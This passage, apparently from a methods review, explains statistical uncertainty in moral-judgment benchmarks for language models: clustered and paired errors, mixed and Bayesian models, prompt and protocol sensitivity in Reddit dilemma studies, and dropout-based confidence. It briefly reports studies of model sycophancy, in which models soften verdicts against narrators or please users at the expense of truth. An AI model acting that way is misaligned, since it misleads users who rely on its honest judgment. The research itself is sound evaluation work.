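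The choice of cluster also determines what a result generalizes to. *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks* (2026) computes intervals with either the subject area or the prompt version as the unit. With subject areas as units, the comparison generalizes to new subjects but treats the prompt versions as fixed. An evaluator who wants to generalize to new areas of morality would likewise have to treat each area as one observation, so a test built on Gert's ten rules would have a sample size of ten.

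### Comparing two models

Many evaluators mainly want to know which of two models scores higher. If both models answer the same scenarios, the evaluator can subtract one score from the other within each scenario and compute the standard error of those differences. A scenario that is hard for both models lowers both scores and largely cancels out:

variance of the difference = variance of mean A + variance of mean B − 2 × covariance of the two means

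In the worked example, suppose a second model has the same two variances as the first, and the two models' true scores have a correlation of 0.5 across scenarios. Treating the two results as unrelated gives a standard error of 0.020 for the difference, while pairing them gives 0.016. A lead of 3.5 percentage points would then have a 95% interval of −0.4 to 7.4 points without pairing and 0.3 to 6.7 points with it. Only the paired analysis shows that chance is unlikely to explain the lead.

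Pairing removes variance between scenarios but leaves the sampling variance, because the two models' random draws are independent, so it works best combined with repeats. Wang measured both kinds of variance for many pairs of models and found that, after pairing, the variance among repeated answers was typically larger than the variance between questions. On HumanEval, a test of 164 programming problems, the smallest significant difference was about 11 points without pairing or averaging repeated answers, and 2 to 4 points with both. The paper's evidence comes largely from coding and mathematics tests. Models that give nearly the same moral verdict every time would gain less from averaging.

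*Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) applies the paired method to 200 prompts with eight responses from each of four models. It warns that a bootstrap must resample whole prompts, with all the models' responses attached, because resampling each model separately loses the covariance.

In the worked example, even a paired test with 200 scenarios needs a real difference of about 4.6 points to detect it 80% of the time at the usual 5% significance level. Detecting a three-point difference as reliably would take about 465 scenarios with ten repeats each. In Miller's example, which has more variation between questions, detecting a three-point difference takes 969 questions, and Miller suggests that new tests contain at least 1,000.

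### Benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy

In February 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (NIST AI 800-3; Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), which names the two estimands in the worked example. It defines benchmark accuracy as performance on a fixed set of questions, and generalized accuracy as performance on all potential questions similar to those in the set. In the example, both estimates are 0.80, with a standard error of 0.008 for benchmark accuracy and 0.014 for generalized accuracy.

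Confusing benchmark accuracy with generalized accuracy can mislead in either direction. According to NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the work, the usual calculation (the standard deviation of the results divided by √n) gives valid intervals for generalized accuracy but unnecessarily wide ones for benchmark accuracy. Two models can also differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. In the worked example, a lead of 2.5 points would be about 2.2 standard errors for the fixed 200 scenarios but only 1.5 for similar scenarios in general. The leading model is better on these 200 scenarios but may not be better on a new set of the same kind.

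Wang considers the fixed set the wrong target for most tests, with exceptions such as a driving theory exam whose questions are public. An ethics test may be another exception if its scenarios are specific acts that a developer has promised its model will never help with. If the score is meant to describe how the model handles moral questions, the evaluator needs generalized accuracy.

To estimate generalized accuracy, Keller and colleagues propose generalized linear mixed models. These are regression models that other fields have long used for repeated measurements. In a common form, the probability p_ij that model j answers scenario i as the key requires is

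log(p_ij / (1 − p_ij)) = a_j + b_i

The left side is the log-odds, which maps probabilities between 0 and 1 onto an unlimited scale. On the right, a_j is the overall performance of model j, and b_i is how easy scenario i is. The evaluator estimates each a_j separately but treats the b_i as draws from a bell curve whose width is estimated from the data. The statistical model is called "mixed" because it combines fixed terms, the a_j, with random terms, the b_i.

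Keller and colleagues fitted mixed models to the results of 22 frontier language models on three tests: GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science), BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning puzzles) and Global-MMLU Lite (general knowledge in many languages). The estimates of generalized accuracy were similar to plain averages but had narrower intervals. The narrower intervals depend on the mixed models' additional assumptions, though there are some ways to check these using the fitted models.

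The mixed models also separated variation between questions from inconsistency on the same question. A group of language models averaged about 83% on two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, one with questions about simple tables and one that asks whether an argument is logically valid. They answered each question more consistently on the tables task but varied more from question to question. In an ethics test, a developer would respond differently to a model that reliably fails one type of case than to one that occasionally fails every type.

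None of the three tests concerns morality, and one assumption may not hold for moral scenarios. The simple equation gives each scenario one level of difficulty for all models. That is plausible for chemistry, but two developers may have trained their models to rank loyalty and honesty differently, so that scenarios that are easy for one model are hard for the other. The evaluator would then need extra terms for each combination of model and moral topic, and more data to estimate them.

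Safety researchers have begun to use the method. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) applies mixed models to BBQ, a test of social bias, and to SafetyBench. These mixed models include a random term for each prompt because the same prompts recur across runs and settings such as web search.

### The dispute over small samples

The central limit theorem justifies the intervals above for large samples, since the mean of many independent scores approximately follows a bell curve. Miller uses the theorem and recommends it for any test with many questions. Bowyer and colleagues accept it for tests with thousands of questions but argue that, with fewer than a few hundred, error bars based on it are usually too narrow.

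Their simulations used samples of 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions. For each size, they drew 100 true performance levels at random and generated 200 artificial datasets per level, 80,000 in all. With 100 independent questions, the textbook interval's coverage was only modestly too low, and the bootstrap's was too low as well. Coverage was worse in more complicated designs. With clustered questions, even Miller's clustered standard errors gave too little coverage in small samples. When the researchers compared two models on the same questions, coverage was far too low for every non-Bayesian method they tried.

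As an alternative, they recommend Bayesian intervals. The evaluator starts with a prior, a distribution that describes which scores seem plausible before the test, and updates it with the results. The middle 95% of the updated distribution is the 95% credible interval. If the prior treats all scores from 0 to 1 as equally likely and S of N independent answers match the key, the updated distribution is

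Beta(1 + S, 1 + N − S)

For 20 matches in 20 scenarios, the credible interval runs from 0.84 to 1.00. Recent results on MoralChoice's clear scenarios show that such scores are realistic for ethics tests.

For clustered data, Bowyer and colleagues give each cluster its own probability, drawn from Beta(dθ, d(1 − θ)), where θ is the overall performance and d controls how similar the clusters are. The same model suits repeated sampling if each scenario counts as a cluster of M answers. The worked example has θ = 0.8 and d = 5. The evaluator knows neither value, so a computer draws thousands of candidate pairs of θ and d from the prior, weights each pair by how well it predicts the observed counts, and computes the interval for θ from the weighted pairs.

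The simulations favor the Bayesian intervals somewhat, because they drew the true performance levels from the same distributions that the Bayesian method used as its priors, which guarantees that a credible interval has the right average coverage. Further simulations with mismatched priors are more persuasive. In those, the Bayesian intervals generally covered the true value at least as often as the normal approximation did.

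For a single score from 200 independent scenarios, the choice between the two methods matters less than the choice of estimand. A drop in coverage from 95% to 92.5% is small compared with the drop to 78% caused by pooling the answers in the worked example. The choice of method matters more when an evaluator divides the 200 scenarios into ten moral topics and reports a score for each, because each topic then has only 20 scenarios and further repeats do not add any.

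### Hierarchical models from the UK AI Security Institute

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, developed a statistical framework called HiBayES for problems like scoring small topics. Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *HiBayES*, call error bars and t-tests a starting point but object that Miller's approach needs roughly 20 to 30 data points per group. Evaluators often have fewer, because a single task for a software agent can cost hundreds of dollars in model calls.

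HiBayES is a Bayesian framework that groups repeats by scenario, scenarios by subtopic, and subtopics by topic. It estimates all levels together, so each estimate also uses data from related ones, which statisticians call partial pooling. Suppose an ethics test has 100 scenarios about honesty with a score of 0.80 and only five about loyalty with a score of 0.40. Analyzed alone, the loyalty score has a very wide interval. Partial pooling moves the loyalty score towards the scores on other topics, because five scenarios are weak evidence for such an unusual result. The honesty score hardly moves. But if the model is in fact bad at loyalty, partial pooling makes it look better than it is until there are more data.

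Luettgau and colleagues demonstrate HiBayES on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, with 1,257 coding questions and 6,768 reasoning questions. The model's estimated scores were 0.47 for coding and 0.84 for reasoning. An average over all the answers would be about 0.78, because reasoning has far more questions, while the HiBayES estimate of overall performance was midway between the two scores. The two methods would also differ on an ethics test with many easy questions about violence and a few hard ones about honesty. Luettgau and colleagues acknowledge that averaging the topic scores with equal weight also removes the imbalance, but they consider that approach unreliable for estimating the standard error. With only two topics, though, the data contain little information about how much topics differ, so the interval for the overall score depends heavily on the prior.

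Their rule for comparing models is weaker. They treat two models as equivalent when the narrower of their two intervals lies entirely inside the wider one. A model tested on three scenarios has such a wide interval that it would count as equivalent to almost any other. Bowyer and colleagues avoid this by computing the distribution of the difference between the models, which also gives the probability that one is better.

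A later example in the UK AI Security Institute's *HiBayES*, a summary of the framework, resembles the moral case more closely. Language models always solved some tasks in GAIA, a test of software agents, and never solved others. Decisive models produce the same pattern on moral scenarios. A statistical model that let the probability of success vary beyond what task difficulty and reasoning effort predicted fitted the GAIA results better than a simple binomial model.

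### Precise scores of the wrong quantity

All these methods measure how far a score might be from its long-run value. The main objection is that this value may have little to do with ethics. Suppose the answer key is wrong for 20 of the 200 scenarios, and a model gives the better answer to every scenario in all ten repeats. It scores 0.90, and its standard error for the 200 scenarios is zero. A model that always matches the key, including its mistakes, scores 1.00. More repeats would produce the same false ranking, and more scenarios from the same people would probably contain the same mistakes.

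The population behind generalized accuracy raises a similar problem, because nobody draws moral scenarios at random from all the moral questions that people face. GPT-4 drafted the clear scenarios in MoralChoice, so the wider standard error for a score on them covers, at best, other scenarios that GPT-4 would have drafted from the same instructions, and not the questions that nurses ask.

Keough's study of Gemini models also illustrates how a verdict can fail to measure what it is meant to measure. A model judge rated each response for refusal and for sycophancy, the tendency to please the user at the expense of truth. Whether a response counted as a refusal explained only 29% of the variance in the sycophancy ratings. Many of the prompts asked for praise or agreement and contained no harmful request to refuse. An evaluator could estimate the refusal rate on such prompts very precisely and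 still know little about flattery. The result rests mainly on one judge's ratings, and the human check was weak because the five raters were the author, three relatives and one other person the author knew.

Miller explicitly sets aside the merits of particular tests, so the objection doesn't refute his formulas. A sound test with a large sampling error is also of little use for comparing models. Statistical models can help find bad questions. In the NIST study, the estimated difficulty of GPQA-Diamond questions for the models was only weakly related to the question writers' difficulty labels, which led NIST to ask whether the labels were accurate. In an ethics test, if models that otherwise score high consistently fail a scenario, its answer key is worth rechecking. But this check only catches mistakes that stand out from the rest of the key. If a key consistently ranked obedience above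 honesty, models with the same preference would score highest, and no single scenario would look unusual.

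## The view that wording and protocol matter more than repeats

Suppose that in all ten repeats of the nurse's case, a model recommends reporting the error. The evaluator then moves the instructions to another part of the prompt, and the model recommends silence in all ten repeats. Each set of answers has an entropy of zero, so neither set alone shows that the recommendation depends on where the instructions appear. Researchers who hold the third view think milder versions of this effect are common in moral tests, so an error bar based only on repeats is too narrow.

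The main evidence comes from van Nuenen and Sachdeva's *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026). They collected 2,939 posts from r/AmItheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a personal conflict and ask who was in the wrong. The posts date from January to March 2025, which reduces the chance that the models had seen them in training. At a temperature of 0.4, four models from late 2024 and early 2025 assigned each post one of five verdicts: the narrator is at fault, the other party is, both are, neither is, or the post gives too little information to tell.

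### Flip rates on Reddit dilemmas

Each model judged every original post three times, and its most frequent verdict became the reference. A fifth model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, wrote eleven altered versions of each post. Three contained surface edits, such as an extra sentence about the weather. Two retold the story from another point of view, either in neutral first-person language or in the third person, with the narrator called "the main person". Six added a persuasive cue, such as a remark that the narrator's friends think they overreacted. The four models judged each altered version once, for a total of 129,156 judgments.

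For a smaller sample, the researchers changed the protocol but not the post. In the original protocol, they asked the model for a verdict and then an explanation. One alternative reversed that order. Another moved the instructions to the system prompt, a separate message for a developer's standing instructions to the model. A third removed the instructions and the list of verdicts, so the model received only the post and gave a free-form reply. A classifier model then sorted these replies into the five verdicts.

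| | GPT-4.1 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | DeepSeek V3 | Qwen2.5-72B | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise floor | 3.9% | 6.2% | 13.4% | 9.8% | 8.3% |
| Surface edits | 7.3% | 7.1% | 8.2% | 7.6% | 7.5% |
| Persuasive cues | 12.1% | 10.7% | 10.6% | 10.0% | 10.8% |
| Point of view | 17.2% | 22.8% | 27.0% | 30.2% | 24.3% |
| Explanation before verdict | 21% | 13% | 27% | 30% | 22.8% |
| Instructions in system prompt | 39% | 11% | 19% | 21% | 22.5% |
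| No forced choice | 47% | 53% | 51% | 69% | 55% |

The noise floor here is the share of posts on which the three runs of the original disagreed. The other rows are flip rates. GPT-4.1 is the strongest evidence for the third view. It was the most consistent of the four models across repeats, so an evaluator who had relied on repeats would have called it the most dependable, yet moving the instructions changed more of its verdicts than any other model's.

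In one post, a man questioned his girlfriend's wish for caffeinated tea, because caffeine makes her anxious. For the original post, three of the four models returned a verdict that no one was at fault. The altered version replaced his closing question with "I don't think I did anything wrong here", and three of the four models returned a verdict that he was at fault.

### What the flip rates include

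The noise floor measures how often three runs fail to agree, while the flip rate measures how often a run on an edited version differs from the majority of those three. Suppose only two verdicts compete and the rarer one has probability q. Three runs fail to agree with probability 3q(1 − q). A fourth run without an edit differs from the majority of the first three with probability q(1 − q)(1 + 4q(1 − q)), which is between one third and two thirds as large. If an edit had no effect, a noise floor of 8.3% would therefore correspond to a flip rate of only about 3% to 6%. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva conclude that surface edits stay within the noise, but the flip rate for these edits is 7.5%, which is above that range, so they probably have a small effect.

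The point-of-view versions also changed the prompt. The original asked whether the poster was "the asshole" and offered the forum's abbreviations as labels. The prompts for the retold posts used other labels, such as "Main_At_Fault", and the first-person prompts also asked a different question. The 24.3% therefore reflects both the new narration and the new answer format, and the design can't separate their effects. Two reviewers checked 100 altered texts and agreed that all preserved the core conflict, though one noticed unintended changes in 19.

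The protocol figures are less certain than the others. They rest on 100 unaltered posts per model, so each model's rate has a standard error of up to five points. The posts were also chosen to make four verdicts equally common, whereas more than half of the verdicts in the full collection blamed the other party. Those verdicts are the most stable. In a larger protocol sample of 1,200 original and altered texts, about 40% of them changed under at least one alternative protocol, compared with about 80% for each of the other three. Restoring the natural mix would lower the average from about 71% to about 58%. The noise floor would also be higher on the balanced sample than on the full collection. Chance might explain much of the change for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose verdicts changed in 13% and 11% of cases under the two structured alternatives. It can't explain GPT-4.1's 39%, though the system-prompt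 version also used shorter definitions of the verdicts, so the position of the instructions was not the only difference.

The 55% for free replies includes errors in classifying them. Two people who labeled a sample of the replies agreed on about two thirds, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.57, where 0 means no agreement beyond chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The classifier agreed with each of them less often than they agreed with each other. It found no verdict in 40% of the replies, while the two people found none in 15% to 19%. Agreement was much better on the simpler question of whether a reply holds the narrator at least partly responsible, with a kappa of 0.76 between the two people. On that question, removing the forced choice changed the model's answer from blaming the narrator to clearing them in 775 cases, and from clearing to blaming in 100.

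### Repeats as a warning sign

Although repeats don't measure the effect of a new wording, they partly indicate which scenarios it will affect. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva drew 15 answers to each of 200 original posts and computed the entropy of each post's verdicts, divided by its maximum so that it runs from 0 to 1. They checked whether verdicts flipped more often in the altered versions of high-entropy posts.

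This check can produce a spurious correlation if the evaluator uses the same run both as the reference and to compute the entropy. An unusual verdict in that run raises the entropy and also makes nearly every altered version look like a flip, so entropy and apparent flips would be correlated even if the post were no more fragile than others. To avoid this, the researchers took the reference verdict from run 1 and computed the entropy from runs 2 to 15.

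In this split-sample analysis, the correlation between entropy and flip rate ranged from 0.23 for GPT-4.1 to 0.49 for DeepSeek V3, so entropy accounts for 5% to 24% of the variation in flip rates. The paper's abstract gives a higher range of correlations, 0.37 to 0.71, but the split-sample figures are safer to quote. On a fitted curve, the probability of a flip is 15% to 25% for posts with an entropy of 0.05 (a split of about 98 to 2 between two verdicts) and 35% to 55% for posts with an entropy of 0.4 (roughly 65 to 35). An evaluator can therefore use repeats to find scenarios that need testing in more wordings, but unanimous repeats do not show that a verdict is stable.

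Extended reasoning did little to make verdicts more consistent across protocols. The researchers ran four reasoning models on the 1,200 texts under the three protocols with a fixed list of verdicts and found an overall flip rate of 19.4%. The fairest comparisons are between closely related models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave the same verdict under all three protocols for 69.2% of the texts with extended thinking and 67.8% without it. The figures were 61.3% for DeepSeek R1 and 58.6% for DeepSeek V3, the non-reasoning model R1 is built on. OpenAI's o3-mini was far more consistent than GPT-4.1, at 78.4% against 58.9%, but those two models differ in much more than reasoning.

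### Why more repeats cannot remove the error

Suppose the evaluator wants the action likelihood for the nurse's case averaged over all the ways in which nurses might put the question. Let t be the standard deviation of the action likelihood from one wording to another. If the evaluator draws F wordings at random and M repeats of each, the variance of the overall average is

t²/F + v/(F × M)

where v is the mean sampling variance of a single answer within a wording. As with scenarios, more repeats reduce only the second term, so the standard error stays above

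t/√F

If the average action likelihood in the nurse's case is 0.70 and t is 0.20, most wordings have an action likelihood between 0.5 and 0.9. The mean sampling variance is then 0.70 × 0.30 − 0.20² = 0.17.

| Number of wordings | 1 repeat | 10 repeats | 100 repeats | Unlimited repeats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.46 | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 0.23 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 16 | 0.11 | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

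With one wording, going from 10 to 100 repeats lowers the standard error only from 0.24 to 0.20, and more repeats will barely lower it further. The evaluator would not see the problem, because the formula for a single proportion gives a standard error of about 0.05 for 100 repeats, a quarter of the true figure.

Adding scenarios helps if each wording pushes some scenarios one way and some the other, because these effects cancel out in the average. But if a template pushes all scenarios in the same direction, the whole score shifts, and a test with 1,000 scenarios is as biased as one with 100. Removing the forced choice had this kind of effect on the Reddit posts, since it mostly changed verdicts in the narrator's favor.

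To estimate t, the evaluator needs at least two wordings and at least two repeats of each. The observed proportions differ between wordings partly by chance, so the evaluator subtracts the part that chance would produce:

t² ≈ variance of the F proportions − average of p̂(1 − p̂)/(M − 1)

For the two invented models with six wordings and ten repeats, Model Y's proportions vary less than chance alone would predict, so the estimate of t is zero. For Model X, whose verdict depended on the template, the estimate is 0.47. If the six wordings count as a random sample of possible wordings, the standard error of Model X's average can't fall below 0.47/√6, or 0.19. Its marginal action likelihood of 0.70 is therefore a poor guide to how it would answer a seventh wording.

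With only one answer per wording, an evaluator can't subtract the sampling noise, so all of it looks like an effect of wording. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) compares this to the "fixed-effect fallacy", an error in psychology in which researchers treat a random sample as if it were a fixed quantity. *Brittlebench* (2026), a test of how sensitive models are to changes in prompts, therefore describes its estimate of the variance due to prompts as an upper bound. Evaluators who hold the third view also need repeats, since they can easily exaggerate the effect of wording without them.

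### Randomly drawn wordings and fixed protocols

The limit of t/√F assumes that the wordings are a random sample from some larger population. That is a reasonable approximation for paraphrases of the nurse's question, since it can be paraphrased in endless ways. The assumption doesn't fit a choice such as whether the verdict comes before the explanation. There are only two orders and a developer picks one, so an equally weighted average over both wouldn't describe any system in use.

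*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) treats scenarios, paraphrases and repeats as random, so their contribution to the error shrinks as the evaluator averages over more of them. It treats the model, the temperature and the scoring method as fixed choices. Averaging within one such choice does not reduce its effect, so the evaluator should report how much the result changes under the alternatives. Paraphrases count as a random sample only if they all measure the same thing, which requires keeping the task, the inserted content, the answer format, the level of reasoning and the scoring method the same.

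By that standard, dropping the list of verdicts is a change of protocol, because it alters the answer format. Asking for the explanation first is probably one too, since the model then writes out some reasoning before its verdict. The flip rates for these changes are best read as separate comparisons, because pooling them into a single t would give a number that depends on which protocols were in the study.

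Holding the wordings fixed also limits what a confidence interval covers. In his study of yes-no bias, Huang resamples only the dilemmas, so his intervals apply to other dilemmas put in the same question forms. Each comparison has at most 18 dilemmas, and the study's 1.35 million calls add precision without adding dilemmas or question forms.

### Results on newer models

All four models in the Reddit study are now old. Huang's experiment, with ten Claude, GPT and Gemini models in 23 configurations, is the closest to a repeat of it on 2026 models. He systematically varied whether the question asked the model to approve or oppose a course of action, which answer came first, and which labels stood for the answers. In every configuration, at least one of these changes had an effect whose 95% interval excluded zero. With so many comparisons, some intervals would exclude zero by chance, but several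 effects were far too large to be due to chance.

The crossed design also shows why reversing the question is not a sufficient check. Claude Sonnet 4.5's contrast of 0.91 between approving and opposing consists of a pull of 0.70 towards the word "no" and 0.21 towards the option printed last. GPT-5.6-Luna without reasoning had a contrast of only 0.08, so an evaluator who only reversed the question would have passed it. But when Huang replaced "yes" and "no" with neutral labels and balanced their order, the model showed a pull of 0.42 towards the affirmative verdict, whichever label stood for it. This pull fell to 0.22 at the highest reasoning effort tested. All the measured effects were small in Claude Opus 5 at maximum reasoning. Reasoning reduces some effects in some models, but an evaluator can't assume in advance which ones.

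Some answer formats are more robust than others. When Huang asked for ratings on numerical scales in 24 forms, the results varied between forms with a standard deviation of 0.10 to 0.21 on a scale from −1 to 1, after subtracting the sampling variance. The free-text answers he collected were much easier to sort than the Reddit replies, and two judge models from different companies agreed on 99.3% of them. They were probably easier to sort because Huang described two courses of action and asked the model to decide, while van Nuenen and Sachdeva sent only the post, without asking for a judgment.

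The effect of sending the bare post persists in newer models. Li, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses*, gave 200 posts from the same forum to seven models. They first asked each model to comment on "the narrator's actions", in five different wordings, and took the majority verdict. Then they sent the post alone, as if the user had written it. Of the verdicts against the narrator, 27.7% disappeared for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 40.6% for GPT-5. Very few changed in the other direction. Li and colleagues interpret this as sycophancy, but their comparison changes two things at once. In the second version, the model is replying to the person being judged, and it is no longer asked for an evaluation. A reply that avoids the question also counts as a verdict in the narrator's favor.

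Outside moral dilemmas, Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, put ten questions from an international values survey to twelve models under 30 system prompts that differed in tone and in how they described the respondent. When asked whether homosexuality is justifiable, Claude Sonnet 4.6 departed from its reference answer under 25 of the 29 other prompts. Its answers varied less than this count suggests, with a standard deviation of only 1.23 on the ten-point scale. The reference was the answer to a single prompt, so if that answer were unusual, nearly all the others would count as changes. A flip rate also measures how often an answer changes but not how far, which is a weakness for ratings.

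Madur provides the main counter-evidence. He included ten pairs of paraphrased scenarios, and all five of his models, among them GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, gave the same verdict to both versions in nine or ten of the pairs. Turning on extended reasoning changed between 1% and 9% of verdicts on the full set of 100 scenarios. Ten pairs are too few to rule out a serious problem, since agreement on nine of them is compatible with a true agreement rate as low as 60%. But the results are also consistent with the Reddit study. Across all five models, with and without reasoning, the verdict flipped in 6 of 100 paraphrase comparisons, close to the 7.5% flip rate for surface edits in that study. Madur used the same protocol throughout, so his paraphrases do not test the changes that had the largest effects on Reddit posts.

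The choice of prompt also does not dominate in every kind of test. *Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026) compares three common prompting strategies and argues that they account for little of the variance compared with other sources. Repeats still matter for some new models. In *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026), which has models judge persuasive replies to Reddit posts, GPT-5.5 gave the same answer in all three runs 89.8% of the time, while MiniMax-M2.5 did so only 58.5% of the time. For a model like MiniMax-M2.5, an evaluator who skipped repeats to test more wordings could not tell the effect of a wording from chance.

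### When the prompt should stay fixed

An evaluator who tests one deployed system has a good reply to the third view. A hospital that runs an advice tool with a particular system prompt wants to know how the tool behaves with that prompt. How the model would respond to different instructions is irrelevant to that question. The protocol is part of the system, so the error bar should not include uncertainty about it.

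The reply covers only what the developer controls. The hospital can fix the system prompt, the order of verdict and explanation, and the list of options, but nurses will still describe their cases in their own words, so the evaluator still has to sample different wordings. The result also applies only until the developer edits the prompt. GPT-4.1's sensitivity to the position of its instructions suggests that the evaluator should retest even after an edit meant only to tidy up the prompt.

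A claim about the model itself, such as that GPT-4.1 tends to blame the narrator, generalizes beyond one prompt and should be supported by evidence that the tendency holds under others. Many studies still use a single prompt. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) balances the order of the two options but leaves a fuller test of prompt design outside its scope. As a modest standard, Nguyen and Ahmad suggest that researchers choose the system prompt before the study begins and report results for at least one alternative. Choosing in advance prevents researchers from picking the prompt that gives the most convenient result, and reporting an alternative gives readers some idea of how much the results depend on the prompt.

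### When the verdict should change

A flip counts against a model only if the two versions deserve the same verdict. In *LLMs Can Better Capture Human Judgments*, Dillion, Liu and colleagues (2026) object that some rewording tests fail this condition. They cite a 2025 study that changed a few words in each of 30 moral scenarios and found that models' ratings no longer matched those of people. The reworded scenarios included "Person X rescued a tree from an injured kitten". That sentence differs in meaning from the original and may have no clear meaning, so a model that gave it the same rating would be making a mistake. Dillion and colleagues had people rate how confusing each scenario was, and the models agreed better with human judgments on the clear ones.

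Instructions can also change the question. *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?* (2026) gave 12 models four options in each dilemma, two of which offered a way around the original conflict. All 12 chose these alternatives more often when told to consider resolving the conflict than when given no criterion, as models that follow instructions should.

The Reddit edits vary in how well they meet the condition. Adding a sentence about the weather should change nothing, but an admission that the narrator has often behaved this way is evidence about the narrator's character. A sensible judge might well take that into account, just as they might the deliberately altered details in Contextual MoralChoice. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva therefore keep the persuasive cues separate from the other edits. They also concede that retelling a story in the third person can change how much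 intention or responsibility it implies.

The protocol changes are harder to excuse on these grounds, at least where the model still has to choose from the same list of verdicts. Whether the verdict comes before or after the explanation has no bearing on who was at fault. *Do large language models rank moral values?* points out that people's moral judgments also shift with wording and with the order of scenarios, so some sensitivity is not unique to models. But a developer who reorders a prompt may change the verdict for every user with a borderline case, while one person's inconsistency affects the few people who ask for their advice.

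## The view that spread shows moral uncertainty in the model

A person who finds the nurse's case hard may lean towards reporting in the morning and towards silence by the evening. Researchers who hold the fourth view think that a 70/30 split in a model's answers indicates similar uncertainty in the model, and that the entropy of the answers measures it.

The pattern of splits gives the view some support. Most models in the MoralChoice survey gave mixed answers on the ambiguous scenarios and consistent answers on the clear ones, and van Nuenen and Sachdeva found that verdicts on high-entropy posts flipped more often after an edit. One would expect both results if a split reflects the difficulty of a case.

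Some researchers also want models to have this uncertainty. In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) argue that a model that always gives the same recommendation on a contested question makes one of several defensible options look authoritative. They see indecision as a useful signal that a case needs more thought.

However, doubt doesn't normally make people choose at random. Someone who is 70% confident that the nurse should report the error will recommend reporting every time, perhaps with a caveat, so ten forced-choice answers from that person would have zero entropy. Defenders of the view can reply that the model's confidence lies in the probabilities it assigns to the possible answers, and that sampling only estimates them. Researchers can examine those probabilities directly when they are visible.

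### Thirty-two models and a car without brakes

Kwon, Vecchietti and colleagues (2025), in *Dropouts in Confidence*, did this for 32 open models. They used scenarios from the Moral Machine, an online experiment that asks people whom a self-driving car should spare when its brakes fail. The scenarios vary in nine ways: the number of lives, age, fitness, gender, social status, species (humans or pets), whether the pedestrians are obeying the law, whether the victims are passengers or pedestrians, and whether the car must swerve.

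The researchers generated 1,000 scenarios for each dimension. They began the model's answer with the word "Case", so that the next token would be "1" or "2", and read the probabilities of those two tokens. These added up to about 98%, so rescaling them to sum to one changed little.

Confidence varied more between models than between moral dimensions. Most Gemma models were decisive on every dimension, and most Llama models were not. People, by contrast, strongly prefer to save more lives but are highly uncertain whether the car should swerve or stay on course. Most models were about equally confident on both questions. *Beyond Sycophancy* (2026) describes a similar gap between newer models that rated moral cases on a seven-point scale. The most likely rating had a probability of 0.98 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and about 0.69 for DeepSeek-V3.2. These results fit poorly with the fourth view, because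 if a split measures how hard a question is for the model, it should depend mainly on the question.

### Dropout as a second kind of Monte Carlo

Kwon and colleagues then made the models noisier with dropout, a technique used in training neural networks. At each training step, the software switches off a random part of the network, so that the network learns not to rely on any single part. Developers normally turn dropout off when training ends, but Kwon and colleagues turned it on while the models answered. They applied it in the attention layers, where a model computes how much weight to give each earlier token, and set 5% or 10% of these weights to zero at random.

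Sampling with dropout is also a Monte Carlo method, but it samples networks instead of answers. In ordinary repeated sampling, the network stays the same and only the sampled tokens vary. With dropout, each run uses a copy of the network with some units randomly switched off, and the evaluator compares the probabilities that the copies assign. Suppose 100 copies all give reporting the error a probability of about 0.7. Small changes to the network then barely affect the probability. If half the copies give 0.95 and the other half 0.45, the average is still 0.7, but small changes to the network can shift the probability a lot. Statisticians often use this variation between copies to estimate epistemic uncertainty, which is easiest to justify when the network was also trained with dropout.

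To compare the models with people, Kwon and colleagues collected written answers to 10,000 further scenarios that mixed the dimensions. For each dimension they computed the average marginal component effect, which is how much an attribute, such as being young, changes the probability that the model spares a character. The distance from human preferences is

distance = √(Σ (human effect − model effect)²), summed over the nine dimensions

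At a dropout rate of 0.10, the distance fell for 24 models, rose for seven and stayed the same for one. Across all 32 models, it fell by an average of 0.145. Llama-3.1-70B, already one of the closest to people, went from 0.703 to 0.550, and Qwen3-1.7B had the largest fall, from 1.808 to 1.300. For the smallest Llama model, the distance rose from 1.170 to 1.291. Kwon and colleagues conclude that less confident models make choices more like people's.

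### What the entropy decomposition measures

To connect these gains to uncertainty, they split each model's entropy into two parts. Here p(x) is the model's probability of a given choice in scenario x, and H is the entropy:

total entropy = H(average of p(x) over scenarios)

conditional entropy = average of H(p(x)) over scenarios

mutual information = total entropy − conditional entropy

The arithmetic is the same as for Models X and Y, whose marginal action entropy came from both splits within wordings and differences between wordings. The difference between the two entropies means different things depending on what the evaluator averages over.

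| Average taken over | What the difference measures |
|---|---|
| Wordings of one scenario | How much the answer depends on the wording |
| Scenarios | How much the answer depends on the scenario |
| Dropout copies of the network, for one scenario | How much the answer depends on details of the network |

Only the mutual information taken over dropout copies estimates epistemic uncertainty about the model. Kwon and colleagues mention that quantity and give it its own symbol, but the mutual information in their results is taken over scenarios, which makes it close to the opposite of doubt. It is 0.53 bits for a model that chooses Case 1 with probability 0.9 in half the scenarios and 0.1 in the other half, and zero for a model that gives both cases a probability of 0.5 in every scenario.

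Conditional entropy comes closer to what people mean by doubt about a case, and dropout did not detectably change it. Total entropy rose because mutual information rose. On average, the noisy models' choices were as uncertain within each scenario as before, but they differed more between scenarios. Kwon and colleagues also found that models with larger increases in mutual information moved closer to people, while changes in conditional entropy had no significant relationship with the distance from people, so the result doesn't connect human-like choices with doubt.

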